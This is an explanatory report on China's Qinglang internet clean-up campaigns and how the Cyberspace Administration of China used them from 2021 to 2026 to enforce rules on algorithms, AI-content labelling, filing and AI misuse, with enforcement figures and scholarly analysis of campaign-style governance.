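# China's Qinglang internet clean-up campaigns and the enforcement of AI content rules

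## What the Qinglang campaigns are and how they came to cover AI

Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright") is a series of clean-up campaigns that China's national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has run since 2016. Each campaign lasts for a set time and addresses a published list of problems on websites, apps and social media platforms. The CAC first targeted pornography and violent material, then expanded to rumours, celebrity fan clubs, live-streaming and the algorithms that determine what people see online. In 2025 and 2026 it ran campaigns specifically on artificial intelligence to enforce rules that Chinese regulators have written since 2021.

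### One office with two names

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is both a state regulator and an office of the Chinese Communist Party. Under its state name (国家互联网信息办公室), it issues regulations that bind companies, such as its 2021 provisions on recommendation algorithms (*互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定*). The CAC's director signed those provisions together with the heads of the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. Under its Party name (中央网信办), the CAC is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. It usually runs Qinglang under its Party name.

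English-language coverage tends not to distinguish between the two. Jiang (2026), in *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*, a report for the state newspaper China Daily, calls the Commission's office China's top cyberspace regulator. For most purposes this does no harm, since the people are the same. But the Party name matters for understanding how a campaign is carried out, because the CAC sends its campaign notices to the cyberspace offices of the provincial Party committees, which then deal with the companies in their territory.

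### What a special campaign consists of

The CAC calls this kind of time-limited enforcement drive a special campaign (专项行动, also translated "special action"). Each one has a notice, a list of targets, phases and published results. The notice of 8 April 2022 for a campaign on algorithms is a good example. DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University, published it in English as *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022).

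The campaign was to run until early December. Companies first had to check their own compliance with the new provisions on recommendation algorithms and correct any problems. Joint teams under the CAC would then visit some of them, and local cyberspace offices could choose others to inspect in their own regions. Officials were also to press companies to register their algorithms with the CAC (known as filing) and to appoint staff responsible for algorithm security. Inspectors were to give companies with weak measures a deadline to fix them and punish violations under the provisions.

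The campaign therefore relied on an existing regulation and added a timetable, a set of priorities and a demand for officials' attention. Much of the notice concerns the officials themselves. The CAC told them to put the campaign on their "schedule of key work" and warned them against leaking information and favouring relatives and friends.

The campaigns vary in length and structure. The Spring Festival campaigns of 2023 and 2026 lasted a month each, and the 2022 algorithm campaign lasted about eight months. Xinhua's *中央网信办部署开展“清朗·未成年人网络保护”专项行动* (2026) describes a four-month campaign to protect minors, which has two phases. In the first, officials target harmful posts, chats and sales tactics during the summer holiday. In the second, they focus on the design of platforms' recommendation systems, education sections and the restricted mode that apps offer to children.

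### The series from 2016 to 2026

The 2016 campaigns included children's apps, website directories and illegal material on cloud storage. That November the CAC reported that it had shut down 1.045 million accounts and 1.29 million online spaces and groups for spreading obscene or violent content, and that the police had arrested more than 17,000 suspects. Over the next few years, campaigns under the Qinglang name did not follow a regular schedule. In 2019 the CAC ran a six-month drive on the "network ecology" under a different title, while Hebei province used the Qinglang name for its own campaign.

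The CAC has run Qinglang campaigns every year since May 2020, when it opened an eight-month campaign against pornography, cyberbullying, malicious marketing and violations of privacy. At a press conference on 8 May 2021, it instead presented eight separate campaigns for the year, and it has worked from annual lists since.

| Year | Campaigns on the CAC's list | Algorithms and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 | Algorithm abuse |
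| 2022 | 10 (13 run) | Comprehensive governance of algorithms |
| 2023 | 9 | None on the list; a December drive on short videos included AI fakes |
| 2024 | 10 | Labelling of generative AI; typical algorithm problems, added in November |
| 2025 | 8 | AI misuse |
| 2026 | At least 5 individual campaigns | AI-generated disinformation and low-grade content |

The 2021 list included paid commenters, fake traffic, intrusive pop-up notifications and the protection of minors over the summer. It also included "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of its history that it considers distorted, in time for the Party's hundredth anniversary. The best-known campaign that year was against fan culture, where online supporters of rival celebrities attacked one another and spent heavily to push their idols up popularity charts. By early August officials had removed more than 150,000 posts and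 closed more than 1,300 groups, and at the end of that month the CAC ordered platforms to abolish celebrity rankings. These lists combine consumer complaints, child protection and political control, as do the later AI campaigns.

The Chinese industry site ganhuoku.cn compared four years of the CAC's annual lists and found that seven of the eight items for 2025 continued work from earlier years. It also noted that the CAC published the 2025 list on 21 February, whereas earlier lists had usually come out in mid-March.

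Individual notices give a partial picture of the 2026 campaigns. In *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"* (2026), translated by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, the CAC cites its "work arrangements" for the 2026 series and opens a two-month campaign against malicious publicity about companies. Another notice, which the site GMT8 Press carried under the title *Cyberspace Administration of China*, starts a three-month campaign on misleading account names. With the Spring Festival campaign in February, the AI campaign that began on 30 April and the campaign on minors in July, that makes at least five. There may well be more, because the annual lists have never been complete; in 2022, for example, the CAC planned ten campaigns and ran thirteen.

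The totals are large. By October 2020 the CAC had closed 13,942 websites and more than 5.78 million accounts, a count it published jointly for Qinglang and a parallel drive on online-course platforms. For the thirteen campaigns of 2022 it reported:

- more than 54.3 million pieces of illegal or harmful information removed
- more than 6.8 million accounts dealt with
- 260,000 groups and forums closed
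- more than 2,890 apps and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one) taken down
- more than 7,300 websites shut

These are the CAC's own figures, and what they count changes from year to year. The 2020 figure is for accounts closed, while the accounts "dealt with" in 2022 may not all have been closed, so the figures indicate scale but can't be used to establish a trend. Formal penalties against companies are far fewer. According to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026), local branches of the CAC summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for talks in 2025, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators. Those totals cover all of the branches' enforcement, including data security and personal information, and Qinglang is only part of it.

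### Algorithms first, then AI

The Qinglang campaigns first covered algorithms in 2021, when a campaign on algorithm abuse dealt with platforms that used recommendation systems to send different news to different groups of readers. That autumn nine agencies set out broader aims in *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021), which is available in English from DigiChina. Provisions on recommendation algorithms followed at the end of December and took effect on 1 March 2022. The 2022 algorithm campaign began less than six weeks later, with the stated purpose of putting the provisions into practice. Inspectors were to concentrate on large platforms that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and to urge them to use their algorithms to spread "positive energy", the Party's phrase for uplifting content.

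With generative AI, the campaign came before the detailed rules. In March 2024, the CAC included the labelling of AI-generated content in its list of campaigns. The campaign targeted unlabelled synthetic content and accounts that used generative tools for rumours and marketing. General duties to label such material already existed, but the CAC didn't release a draft of the detailed standard for comment until September 2024, according to ganhuoku.cn, and the final rules took effect a year later. Platforms therefore faced a labelling campaign about eighteen months before they had a uniform technical method for complying.

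The next campaign, "Governance of Typical Issues of Online Platform Algorithms", returned to recommendation systems and was more demanding. It was not on the list for 2024. The notice is dated 12 November 2024, according to *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, a compliance guide by 蔡 (Cai) from the law firm Guantao. The CAC announced it on 24 November. The CAC, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator ran the campaign together. The same four agencies had signed the provisions on recommendation algorithms three years earlier.

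They named five problems. The first was the "information cocoon", a feed that shows the user little variety. The others were the manipulation of trending lists, the pursuit of profit at the expense of gig workers, price discrimination against regular customers, and a vaguer failure to offer algorithmic services that benefit users. TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024) uses food delivery as its example of gig work, where working conditions depend heavily on the software that assigns orders.

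The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues* reports that companies had until 31 December, about five weeks from the announcement, to examine and correct themselves. Officials would verify the results in January and finish assessing their effect by 14 February 2025. A campaign could give companies much more detailed instructions than the regulation behind it. In this one, platforms could not push highly repetitive content, make users pick interest tags, or charge different prices for the same product according to a customer's age, occupation or spending level. The agencies also supplied a checklist, and Cai's guide to it shows that companies had to account for how users choose their interests, how the platform manages the tags it attaches to them, and whether its measures against addiction work.

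The CAC published the outcome on 22 May 2025, three months after the deadline. As reported in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down* (Dou, 2025), it gave examples of new features but none of the usual totals. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, now let users review what they had recently watched and adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu, a social and shopping platform, had a similar tool and an "Explore More" button. Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and Bilibili had also made changes. A CAC official conceded that some of the features worked poorly and that feeds still fell short of public expectations, and promised regular inspections. That is a frank result for a regulator to publish, but it leaves open how many people use the features and whether their feeds became more varied.

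The CAC's campaign against AI misuse began in April 2025, though some secondary accounts date it to November 2024, probably because they confuse it with the campaign just described. A second AI campaign followed on 30 April 2026, aimed at disinformation, violations of minors' rights and what Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) calls "digital swill", meaning incoherent or harmful machine-made material.

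By then, campaigns on other subjects also covered AI, even though their titles didn't mention it. The 2026 Spring Festival campaign covered AI misuse. The July 2026 notice on minors lists AI parodies of classic cartoons with added violence, mass-produced AI short dramas, chatbot characters that produce suggestive content, and sellers who teach children to get past facial-recognition checks with face-swapping tools.

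### The rules that the AI campaigns enforce

These campaigns draw on four sets of rules. The oldest is the provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. Their name is a little misleading, because Article 2's definition of a recommendation algorithm lists technology that generates or synthesises content before it lists personalised feeds. Providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations and must label synthetic content before passing it on. They may not design algorithms that encourage addiction or use algorithms to impose unreasonable differences in price. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must also file their algorithms with the CAC. The draft put the CAC alone in charge, but DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) notes that the final text brought in other agencies.

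The provisions on deep synthesis took effect in January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulatory term for using deep learning and similar techniques to produce text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes, including deepfakes. Providers must verify users' identities and conspicuously label output that could mislead the public. If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must prompt users to get consent from the people whose faces or voices they edit. The provisions also ban using the technology to make fake news.

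The interim measures on generative AI followed in August 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China. They cover how a company builds its model as well as what the model produces. Training data must come from lawful sources, must not infringe intellectual property, and needs consent or another legal basis where it contains personal information. The measures also prohibit various kinds of output, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and false information. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. Services that can influence public opinion need both a security assessment and a filing.

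The labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, set technical procedures for duties that were previously looser. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* explains that the measures and a mandatory national standard together require two kinds of mark, one that people can perceive and a hidden one that lets regulators verify where the content came from. The hidden mark sits in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute content must check for it and add a visible notice to what they identify as AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the user declares the content to be synthetic, or the platform detects signs that it is, the platform must mark it as possible or suspected AI-generated content. Users must declare synthetic material when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

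## How the AI campaigns of 2025 and 2026 were carried out

The CAC opened its two AI campaigns on 30 April 2025 and 30 April 2026. The first targeted the "abuse of AI technology" (整治AI技术滥用) and was planned to last three months, while the second targeted "disorder in AI applications" (整治AI应用乱象) and was planned to last four. In both campaigns, officials dealt first with the models, apps and tools that produce synthetic content, and then with the content itself and the people who post it. The 2026 campaign is easier to follow from start to finish because the CAC published results for both phases.

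### The target lists

Each notice centers on a list of problems. Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign* gives the 2025 list in English, and GMTEight's *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action* gives a rough translation of the 2026 list. Both lists are shortened below, in the CAC's order.

| Phase | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Unfiled models; "one-click undressing"; cloning faces and voices without consent | Unfiled models |
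| | Tutorials for illegal AI tools, and sales of them | Weak safety review and filtering |
| | Poorly managed training data | Unsafe or unlawfully sourced training data |
| | Weak security measures | AI data poisoning |
| | Missing labels | Missing or non-standard labels |
| | Unsafe answers on medicine and finance, and to minors | Illegal uses, such as cyberattacks and data theft |
| | | Poorly managed open-source models |
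| Second | Rumours | Altered classics and "digital swill" |
| | False information | False information |
| | Pornographic and vulgar content | Impersonation |
| | Impersonation | Violent and vulgar content |
| | Paid or automated posting ("water armies") | Harm to minors |
| | Illegal AI products and services | Paid or automated posting |
| | Harm to minors | Illegal AI products and services |

Much of the 2026 list came from the 2025 campaign, where failure to file a model was part of the first target and weak content review was part of the fourth. In 2026 the CAC made failure to file a separate target and described the safety failures in more detail. These failures included base models without adequate safeguards, "deviations in value orientation" during training, and chatbots whose answers contained links to illegal material.

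AI data poisoning, which means planting false or promotional material so that AI models or assistants repeat it, was a new target. The CAC's examples were tampering with training data, forging authoritative-looking data, and malicious marketing through generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of publishing content designed to make AI assistants recommend a client. The CAC also targeted people who sold tutorials and tools for poisoning, and operators of AI assistants whose products did not cross-check the sources they cited or link to them.

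The CAC also turned to open-source communities, where developers share models and datasets. It wanted identity checks, reviews of uploaded data and code, and prompt action on high-risk material. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) also lists digital humans and AI agents as additions to the campaign. The CAC was concerned about virtual presenters that give financial or medical advice, and agents that steal users' data or account keys.

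The first target in the second phase was "digital swill". In 2025 the CAC had objected to content farms that produced near-identical articles to attract traffic. In 2026 it objected to AI content with muddled logic or no value, and to AI remakes of classic novels and films that added violence or vulgarity. A post could fall into this category even if it was not false, obscene or unlabelled. The CAC gave no test for muddled logic, so platforms had to decide what counted.

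### Smaller drives in early 2026

Shorter campaigns had already covered several of these targets. In January, the broadcasting regulator, the National Radio and Television Administration, started a one-month campaign against AI-altered versions of television classics and stories about revolutionary heroes. Platforms removed more than 23,000 videos and penalised over 100 accounts, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 9)* (2026), and the number of removed videos had reached nearly 29,000 by the end of March.

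The CAC's Spring Festival campaign followed on 12 February. Jiang reported that it covered altered classics and low-quality content mass-produced with AI, and that the CAC told platforms to watch their home pages, trending lists, pop-up alerts and comment sections. The Hong Kong China News Agency put the result at 39,000 accounts in a headline. OECD's *AI Algorithms Used for Content Suppression and Low-Quality Content Cleanup in China* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, gives nearly 40,000 accounts and 708,000 posts, apparently for the same campaign, and links them to AI-generated content, misinformation and illegal activity. The share involving AI is unknown because the campaign also covered displays of wealth, rumours about holiday travel and posts that stoked fear of marriage.

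In February, officials also reported penalising 13,421 accounts and removing more than 543,000 items over unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode (2026). OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), another machine-written entry, gives a figure of over 98,000 accounts by the start of May. If that is right, officials and platforms acted against more accounts over labelling before the 2026 campaign got under way than over all fourteen targets during it.

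### Local offices and companies

The CAC leaves most of the work to local cyberspace offices and companies. In its 2026 notice, it told local offices to go through the target list with the companies based in their area, which were to inspect themselves and fix any gaps they found. In 2025, the CAC also told local offices to cut off the marketing and traffic channels of illegal AI products, according to CGTN (2025).

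The offices had some freedom in how they did this. The CAC described their work in its bulletin on the first phase, which appeared on 6 July 2026 as Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026):

- **Beijing** combined companies' self-inspections with routine patrols, technical screening and checks on tip-offs.
- **Shanghai** wrote separate requirements for different types of platform and had platforms improve their reporting channels.
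- **Zhejiang** examined models' review systems, training data and exposure to poisoning, then asked for specific repairs, such as frequent regression tests (repeated tests to catch old faults that return after an update).
- **Guangdong** coordinated several departments and used technical patrols, human reviewers, site visits and summonses.

The CAC's 2 September bulletin on the second phase, published by Xinhua as *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), describes similar regional differences. Beijing had platforms improve their detection of new variants of banned content. Shanghai issued a "knowledge pack" to help the public recognise AI risks, while Zhejiang advised its main platforms one by one. Guangdong held regular meetings with large platforms and pressed individual apps to correct violations.

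The CAC also credits Huawei with adding a check on filing and labelling to its app store in the first phase. The check gives the filing rule more force, because a developer without a filing can lose access to Huawei's customers before any official gets involved. The CAC credits Alibaba with improving its keyword blocking and its digital fingerprinting, which compares content with known violations.

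Three model developers made more technical changes. Zhipu built a review model that handles several kinds of media and added cross-checks for conversations in which the user's intent reverses after several turns. MiniMax blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its AI. DeepSeek added anomaly detection to its data collection and preparation to stop malicious samples from covertly manipulating its models.

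The CAC describes each company's changes in about a clause, with no dates or test results, so it is hard to tell which changes the campaign caused. DeepSeek, for instance, would have reason to keep poisoned data out of its models even without the campaign.

In the second phase, according to the CAC, Douyin, Kuaishou, Weibo and other large content platforms expanded the databases of faces, voiceprints and known violations that they use for detection, and published 46 notices about their own clean-ups. In April, shortly before the campaign began, the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0462号代表建议的答复* (2026), a reply to a member of the city's legislature, said that spotting AI-faked pictures was costly and difficult. Offenders got around the checks with screenshots, photo editing and tools that strip out labels.

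### Reports from the public

In June 2026 the CAC's reporting centre opened a section for AI violations. GMTEight's *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a "Special Reporting Area"* lists the 14 categories of violation the section accepts, which are the same as the campaign notice's targets. People could report violations through the 12377 hotline, a website, an app or the centre's social media accounts. The CAC has not said in its bulletins how many reports the centre received.

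Beijing's cyberspace office had handled only 26 reports through its own channel for AI abuse by 20 June 2025, according to Jiang (2025), in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*. No other figure is available. Chinese internet users are generally willing to complain. They filed 19.46 million reports on all subjects in August 2025 alone, and 18.4 million of those went to the platforms, according to Xinhua's *今年8月全国受理网络违法和不良信息举报1946.4万件* (2025). Most complaints about AI probably went to the platforms too.

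### The published results

| Phase | Bulletin | AI products, websites and apps | Items of content | Accounts | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 20 June 2025 | over 3,500 | over 960,000 | over 3,700 | |
| Second, 2025 | none found | | | | |
| First, 2026 | 6 July 2026 | over 14,000 | over 6 million | over 26,000 | over 1,300 product listings; 9 open-source datasets |
| Second, 2026 | 2 September 2026 | over 2,400 | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 | |

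Searches in Chinese and English found no reported results for the second phase of the 2025 campaign. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of policy changes, also stops at the June bulletin. The CAC said in June that the second phase would include building AI monitoring systems and standardising penalties. There appears to be no public account of how the 2025 campaign dealt with rumours, impersonation or pornographic content.

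The CAC's September 2026 figures must cover only the second phase. The CAC presents them as running totals "to date", but the total of 5.61 million items is lower than the 6 million it had already reported in July.

Between the first phases of 2025 and 2026, the reported number of products rose fourfold, items about sixfold and accounts sevenfold. Part of the increase is due to timing, since the 2026 bulletin came out 67 days after the launch and the 2025 bulletin came out after 51 days. There was also far more AI content to find. According to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), people in China produced more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before.

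The September bulletin ends with example cases in seven groups, one for each target of the second phase. They include:

- accounts that rewrote *Journey to the West* and *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* with lurid plots
- fake disaster and rescue scenes, and AI-generated presenters whose sales pitches misled older people
- face-swapped videos of public figures dancing or kissing, which the accounts used for marketing
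- promotion of software that runs social media accounts automatically while imitating a real person

The CAC lists 23 accounts but masks part of each name with asterisks, and it does the same for four platforms whose AI agents had pornographic or otherwise harmful content. Readers learn what kind of post is risky, but they cannot look up the cases. The CAC also does not say what happened to each account. It says only that all of them were dealt with "according to law and agreement", where "agreement" refers to the platforms' own terms of use.

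### Shanghai's share of the totals

Little is known about how the CAC counts, as local figures show. In June 2025 Shanghai's office reported the removal of more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents, and penalties for more than 1,400 accounts, according to TechNode. Taken at face value, these figures mean Shanghai accounted for about 85% of the items and 77% of the AI products in the national totals the CAC published eight days later, but only 38% of the accounts.

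MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* (2026) reports that between 13 May and 26 June 2026 Shanghai had 17 platforms remove or block 4.87 million items, close 18,000 accounts and take down more than 14,000 agents. Ten days later, the national total for websites, apps and agents combined was also "more than 14,000". This is odd because Shanghai's agents alone would account for that total, yet Beijing's office had also removed a batch of AI apps.

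Shanghai's figures partly reflect where platforms are based. Its office directs Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and the shopping company PDD, so what they remove counts towards Shanghai's figures wherever in China the user lives. Including agents in the count may exaggerate the effect, because many are chatbot characters that users set up, and a single platform can host thousands.

But Shanghai's share of the industry is smaller than these percentages suggest. Douyin, Kuaishou and Weibo are all based in Beijing. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) counts over 200 filed models in the capital, or 30% of the national total. The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality gives 137 for Shanghai, which would be about a fifth.

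Counting rules must therefore matter too, and a figure from Zhejiang is strong evidence of this. Jiang reported that platforms there "intercepted and cleared" more than 25.5 million items and queries in the first phase of 2025. That is over 26 times the national total for items. Interception includes material that a platform blocks before anyone sees it, and a query may be just a request that a user typed into a chatbot. Shanghai's figure of 820,000 seems to be a similar count, since the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation describes it as items that 15 platforms "intercepted and cleaned up".

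The national total therefore can't be a simple sum of local totals, and the percentages above are not reliable estimates of Shanghai's share. But blocked posts do not explain the agent figures, because a platform can only take down an agent that already exists. The location of a few large platforms more likely explains those figures, perhaps together with a narrower national definition of an AI product.

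### From a summons to closure

Having to remove a post does a company little harm, but officials can also penalize the company itself. The mildest measure is a summons (约谈), a meeting at which officials tell managers what is wrong. More severe measures include orders to correct the problem, warnings and fines. Officials can also suspend a service's functions, remove an app from stores or close a website. In the September bulletin, the CAC reserved warnings, fines, removal and closure for AI services that refused to correct their violations, so a company that complies quickly can expect to face only the milder measures.

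Regulators used the milder penalties in a case from 28 April 2026, two days before the second AI campaign began. Inspectors had found labelling failures in three products of ByteDance, the company behind Douyin. Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, lists them as the video editor CapCut (Jianying in China), the character chat app Catbox (Maoxiang) and the image and video generator Dreamina (Jimeng). The CAC directed local offices to summon the operators, according to MLex's *China targets ByteDance apps, website over AI labeling breaches as oversight tightens* (2026). The offices ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the people responsible. The CAC gave no details, according to Reuters' *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026), so it is unclear whether anyone was fined.

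Across all internet enforcement in 2024, officials summoned 11,159 websites and platforms, warned or fined 4,046, ordered 585 to suspend or update functions and took down 200 apps, according to DLA Piper (2025). Together with the industry ministry, they also shut 10,946 websites or revoked their licences. In 2025 summonses fell by almost half, and officials imposed about one fine for every eleven summonses. They also shut 9,637 websites and apps that year, according to Xinhua's *China builds cyber legal framework with over 180 laws, regulations* (2026).

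Officials talk to established platforms and shut down sites they consider illegal from the start. Closures outnumber fines, which suggests that officials do not usually impose progressively harsher penalties on one company. City-level figures also show many interviews and few penalties. In Changsha, the capital of Hunan province, officials held 259 enforcement interviews in 2025 and penalised 15 companies, according to MLex's *China's Changsha cyberspace regulator details 2025 enforcement, flags seven cases* (2026).

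The CAC does not publish such a breakdown for the AI campaigns. The closest equivalent is Shanghai's June 2025 report. By then the city had registered 82 large models and 87 applications. Platforms took down about 2,700 agents, but TechNode mentions penalties for only three services that had failed to register.

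## Why China enforces by campaign, and what else it uses

Chinese officials ran enforcement campaigns long before the internet existed, and most research on these campaigns concerns other policy areas. The usual explanation for them starts with the country's size. Central leaders depend on local officials who know local conditions better and often have reasons to go easy on offenders. The rules are broad, and there is far more to supervise than officials can inspect. A campaign lets central leaders pick a few problems and make them every local office's priority for a few months.

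### What scholars say about campaigns

*Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China*, by the Stanford sociologist Zhou (2022), gives the fullest version of this argument. One of its main cases is a panic of 1768, when rumours spread that sorcerers were stealing people's souls. Local officials correctly judged that the incidents were isolated, but they risked looking foolish if they reported a false alarm and being accused later of hiding something if they stayed silent. The emperor suspected a rebellion and a cover-up, punished officials for shirking and ordered a nationwide hunt. The officials then set aside their own judgement and looked for plotters. By November it was clear that there were none, and the emperor called off the campaign.

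The case shows that a campaign can overcome local inertia even when the centre is wrong about the problem. Zhou draws a general theory from it and from later episodes, including the Great Leap Forward and Xi Jinping's anti-corruption drive. In this theory, routine administration is the norm, and leaders turn to campaigns when a crisis overwhelms it or exposes its failures, or when they want to change direction. They publicise the campaigns to show officials at every level that they are serious.

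Campaigns also need an organisation that can cut across departments, and in China the Party provides it. That helps explain why the CAC usually runs Qinglang under its Party name and why, in its 2022 notice, it told local offices to put the campaign on their schedule of key work. The comparison is limited, though, because officials were themselves the targets in the 1768 panic and in many Party campaigns, whereas Qinglang targets companies and users and relies on officials to carry it out.

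Studies of ordinary regulation come closer:

- Biddulph, Cooney and Zhu (2012), in *Rule of Law with Chinese Characteristics*, studied a campaign of 2004 to 2007 against employers who did not pay wages. They treat it as a response to widespread disregard for the law, and also ask how campaigns shape the development of the law itself.
- Liu, Lo and colleagues (2015), in *Campaign-Style Enforcement and Regulatory Compliance*, looked at energy saving and emission cuts under the 11th Five-Year Plan. They found that campaigns could improve compliance if the centre offered incentives and made clear who was in charge. A published reply, *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, objects that this does not sufficiently explain why some provinces did much better than others.
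- Jasper Habicht studied campaigns against illegal immigration. According to the University of Cologne's *A new book by Jasper Habicht*, these also put pressure on local police who were not enforcing the law, and the government understood that they needed a legal basis.

*The Campaign Enforcement Style* (2016), a chapter in a handbook of comparative law, finds enforcement campaigns in Western countries as well as in China. It describes long periods of lax enforcement followed by short bursts of inspections and tough sanctions. Qinglang departs from that pattern because it runs several campaigns a year, so the quiet periods have become short or disappeared.

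Scholars disagree about what happens when campaigns become regular. Zhou expects them to lose force as officials absorb them into their normal work. *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* is more favourable, based on data from environmental inspections. Before the inspections, economically influential firms broke more standards than other firms and received fewer penalties. Once the inspections became regular, those gaps narrowed, even between rounds. The comparison with AI is loose, since inspectors can measure chimney emissions more easily than they can judge whether a video has "muddled logic", but the findings do show that an annual campaign can remain effective.

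Chinese scholars have raised similar questions about the internet. *中國網絡的運動式治理*, a 2013 article in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, attributes the appeal of internet "special rectification" to its speed and visible results, but warns that overuse hinders settled rules for state power and citizens' rights online. Xiang (2024), in *The Campaign-Style Governance*, also warns that each level of government may raise the target set by the level above. Xiang notes that campaigns can replace routine administration, fill its gaps or work alongside it.

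The AI campaigns mostly do the last two. *Governance Action and Its Transformation of Ecological Security Risks* (Bai and Zhou, 2022) sorts drives on online content into four types: recurring themed campaigns, drives against a specific target, actions against large platforms and emergency responses. The two AI campaigns are closest to the first type. In them, the CAC enforced filing and labelling duties that already applied all year.

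But the CAC sometimes acts before dedicated rules exist. When it added AI agents and digital humans to its targets in April 2026, China had no dedicated rules for agents. The CAC and two other agencies issued a policy document on agents in May, and rules on digital humans were still in draft in mid-2026, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026), a guide for companies. General rules on content and data did apply to both, but companies learned what officials objected to from the campaign notice before there was any dedicated regulation, much as they had in the 2024 labelling campaign. Biddulph and colleagues' question about campaigns and lawmaking is most directly relevant to AI in cases like these.

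### Three accounts of Chinese AI policy

Research on campaigns explains the method but not why the CAC applied it to AI in 2025. The three accounts of AI policy below explain that decision quite differently.

Zhang (2024) argues in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that foreign observers overestimate how restrictive Chinese AI law is. In Zhang's view, the law works largely by signalling to investors and companies that the state wants the industry to grow, and by helping ministries, local governments and businesses coordinate. The state also invests in AI, supplies data and is a large customer, so it has little reason to regulate harshly. Zhang concludes that the rules on generative AI offer the public little protection, and that leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage at the risk of accidents later.

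The campaigns support the claim about leniency, since a company that complied quickly could expect only mild measures. The claim about protection looks weaker than it did in early 2024. Officials have since targeted "undressing" apps, cloned voices and AI presenters that mislead older people, all of which harm identifiable members of the public. The CAC also mobilised local governments to supervise the industry, whereas Zhang describes mobilisation meant to speed it up.

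Those two jobs can conflict. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes provinces competing for AI companies with subsidies and research parks, and Liaoning alone aims for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. A local government that wants to attract a company has a reason not to inspect its training data too closely. Campaigns are supposed to overcome this kind of divided loyalty, although no study cited here tests whether this conflict has weakened AI enforcement.

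Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese leaders loosen control when they feel technologically behind and tighten it when they feel strong. In their account, light regulation ended in early 2020 and a crackdown followed. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and a weak economy then pushed the leadership towards growth. Regulators' draft rules on generative AI required all training data and output to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Regulators softened the final version after scholars objected and companies such as Baidu lobbied. DeepSeek's R1 model restored the leadership's confidence in early 2025, but the economy stayed weak, and Singer and Sheehan left open which would influence regulation more.

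The history of Qinglang fits this fairly well. The algorithm campaigns of 2021 and 2022 fall within the crackdown, the 2023 list left out algorithms and AI, and the first campaign on AI misuse began about three months after R1. The 2024 campaigns on labelling and algorithms fit less well, because both came before R1. That year's algorithm campaign also covered price discrimination and gig work, so consumer complaints may explain it better than national confidence does.

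The weak economy doesn't seem to have held the CAC back in 2026, perhaps because deleting posts and removing unfiled apps costs the leading developers little. Singer and Sheehan point out that a chatbot's bad answer reaches one user, while a viral post reaches millions. That would give officials a reason to tolerate occasional bad answers and concentrate on what people publish with the models, and the second phase of both campaigns did focus on published content.

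Chen and Xu (2025), in *State, society, and market*, studied the protection of minors and the regulation of content. They argue that companies, social groups and local authorities produce the rules together with the central state, and they object to explaining everything by the Party's wish to stay in power. They count corporate documents, such as ByteDance's community conventions, as part of the system. They also expect regulators to adapt old tools to new technology, as the CAC did when it extended Qinglang to AI.

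Companies and members of the public helped carry out the campaigns, but the CAC chose the targets, and its notices give no sign that anyone outside government had a say in them. The softening of the 2023 measures is better evidence for Chen and Xu's argument, because in that case companies and scholars changed the content of a rule.

### Are campaigns the main instrument?

None of these authors calls campaigns China's main instrument of AI governance. Zhou comes closest, calling campaigns a "central and prevalent mechanism" of Chinese governance in general, but also says that routine administration prevails most of the time. Legal 500 describes the 2026 AI campaign as part of a shift towards active supervision and says that enforcement complements the rules. The claim that campaigns are the main instrument is still worth testing, because they get most of the publicity.

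| Instrument | Whom or what it reaches | When |
|---|---|---|
| Filing and security assessment | Public AI services that can influence opinion | Before launch |
| Penalties under standing rules | Companies that breach a duty | All year, after officials find a breach |
| Special campaigns | Products, posts and accounts on the target list | For a few months, mostly after release |
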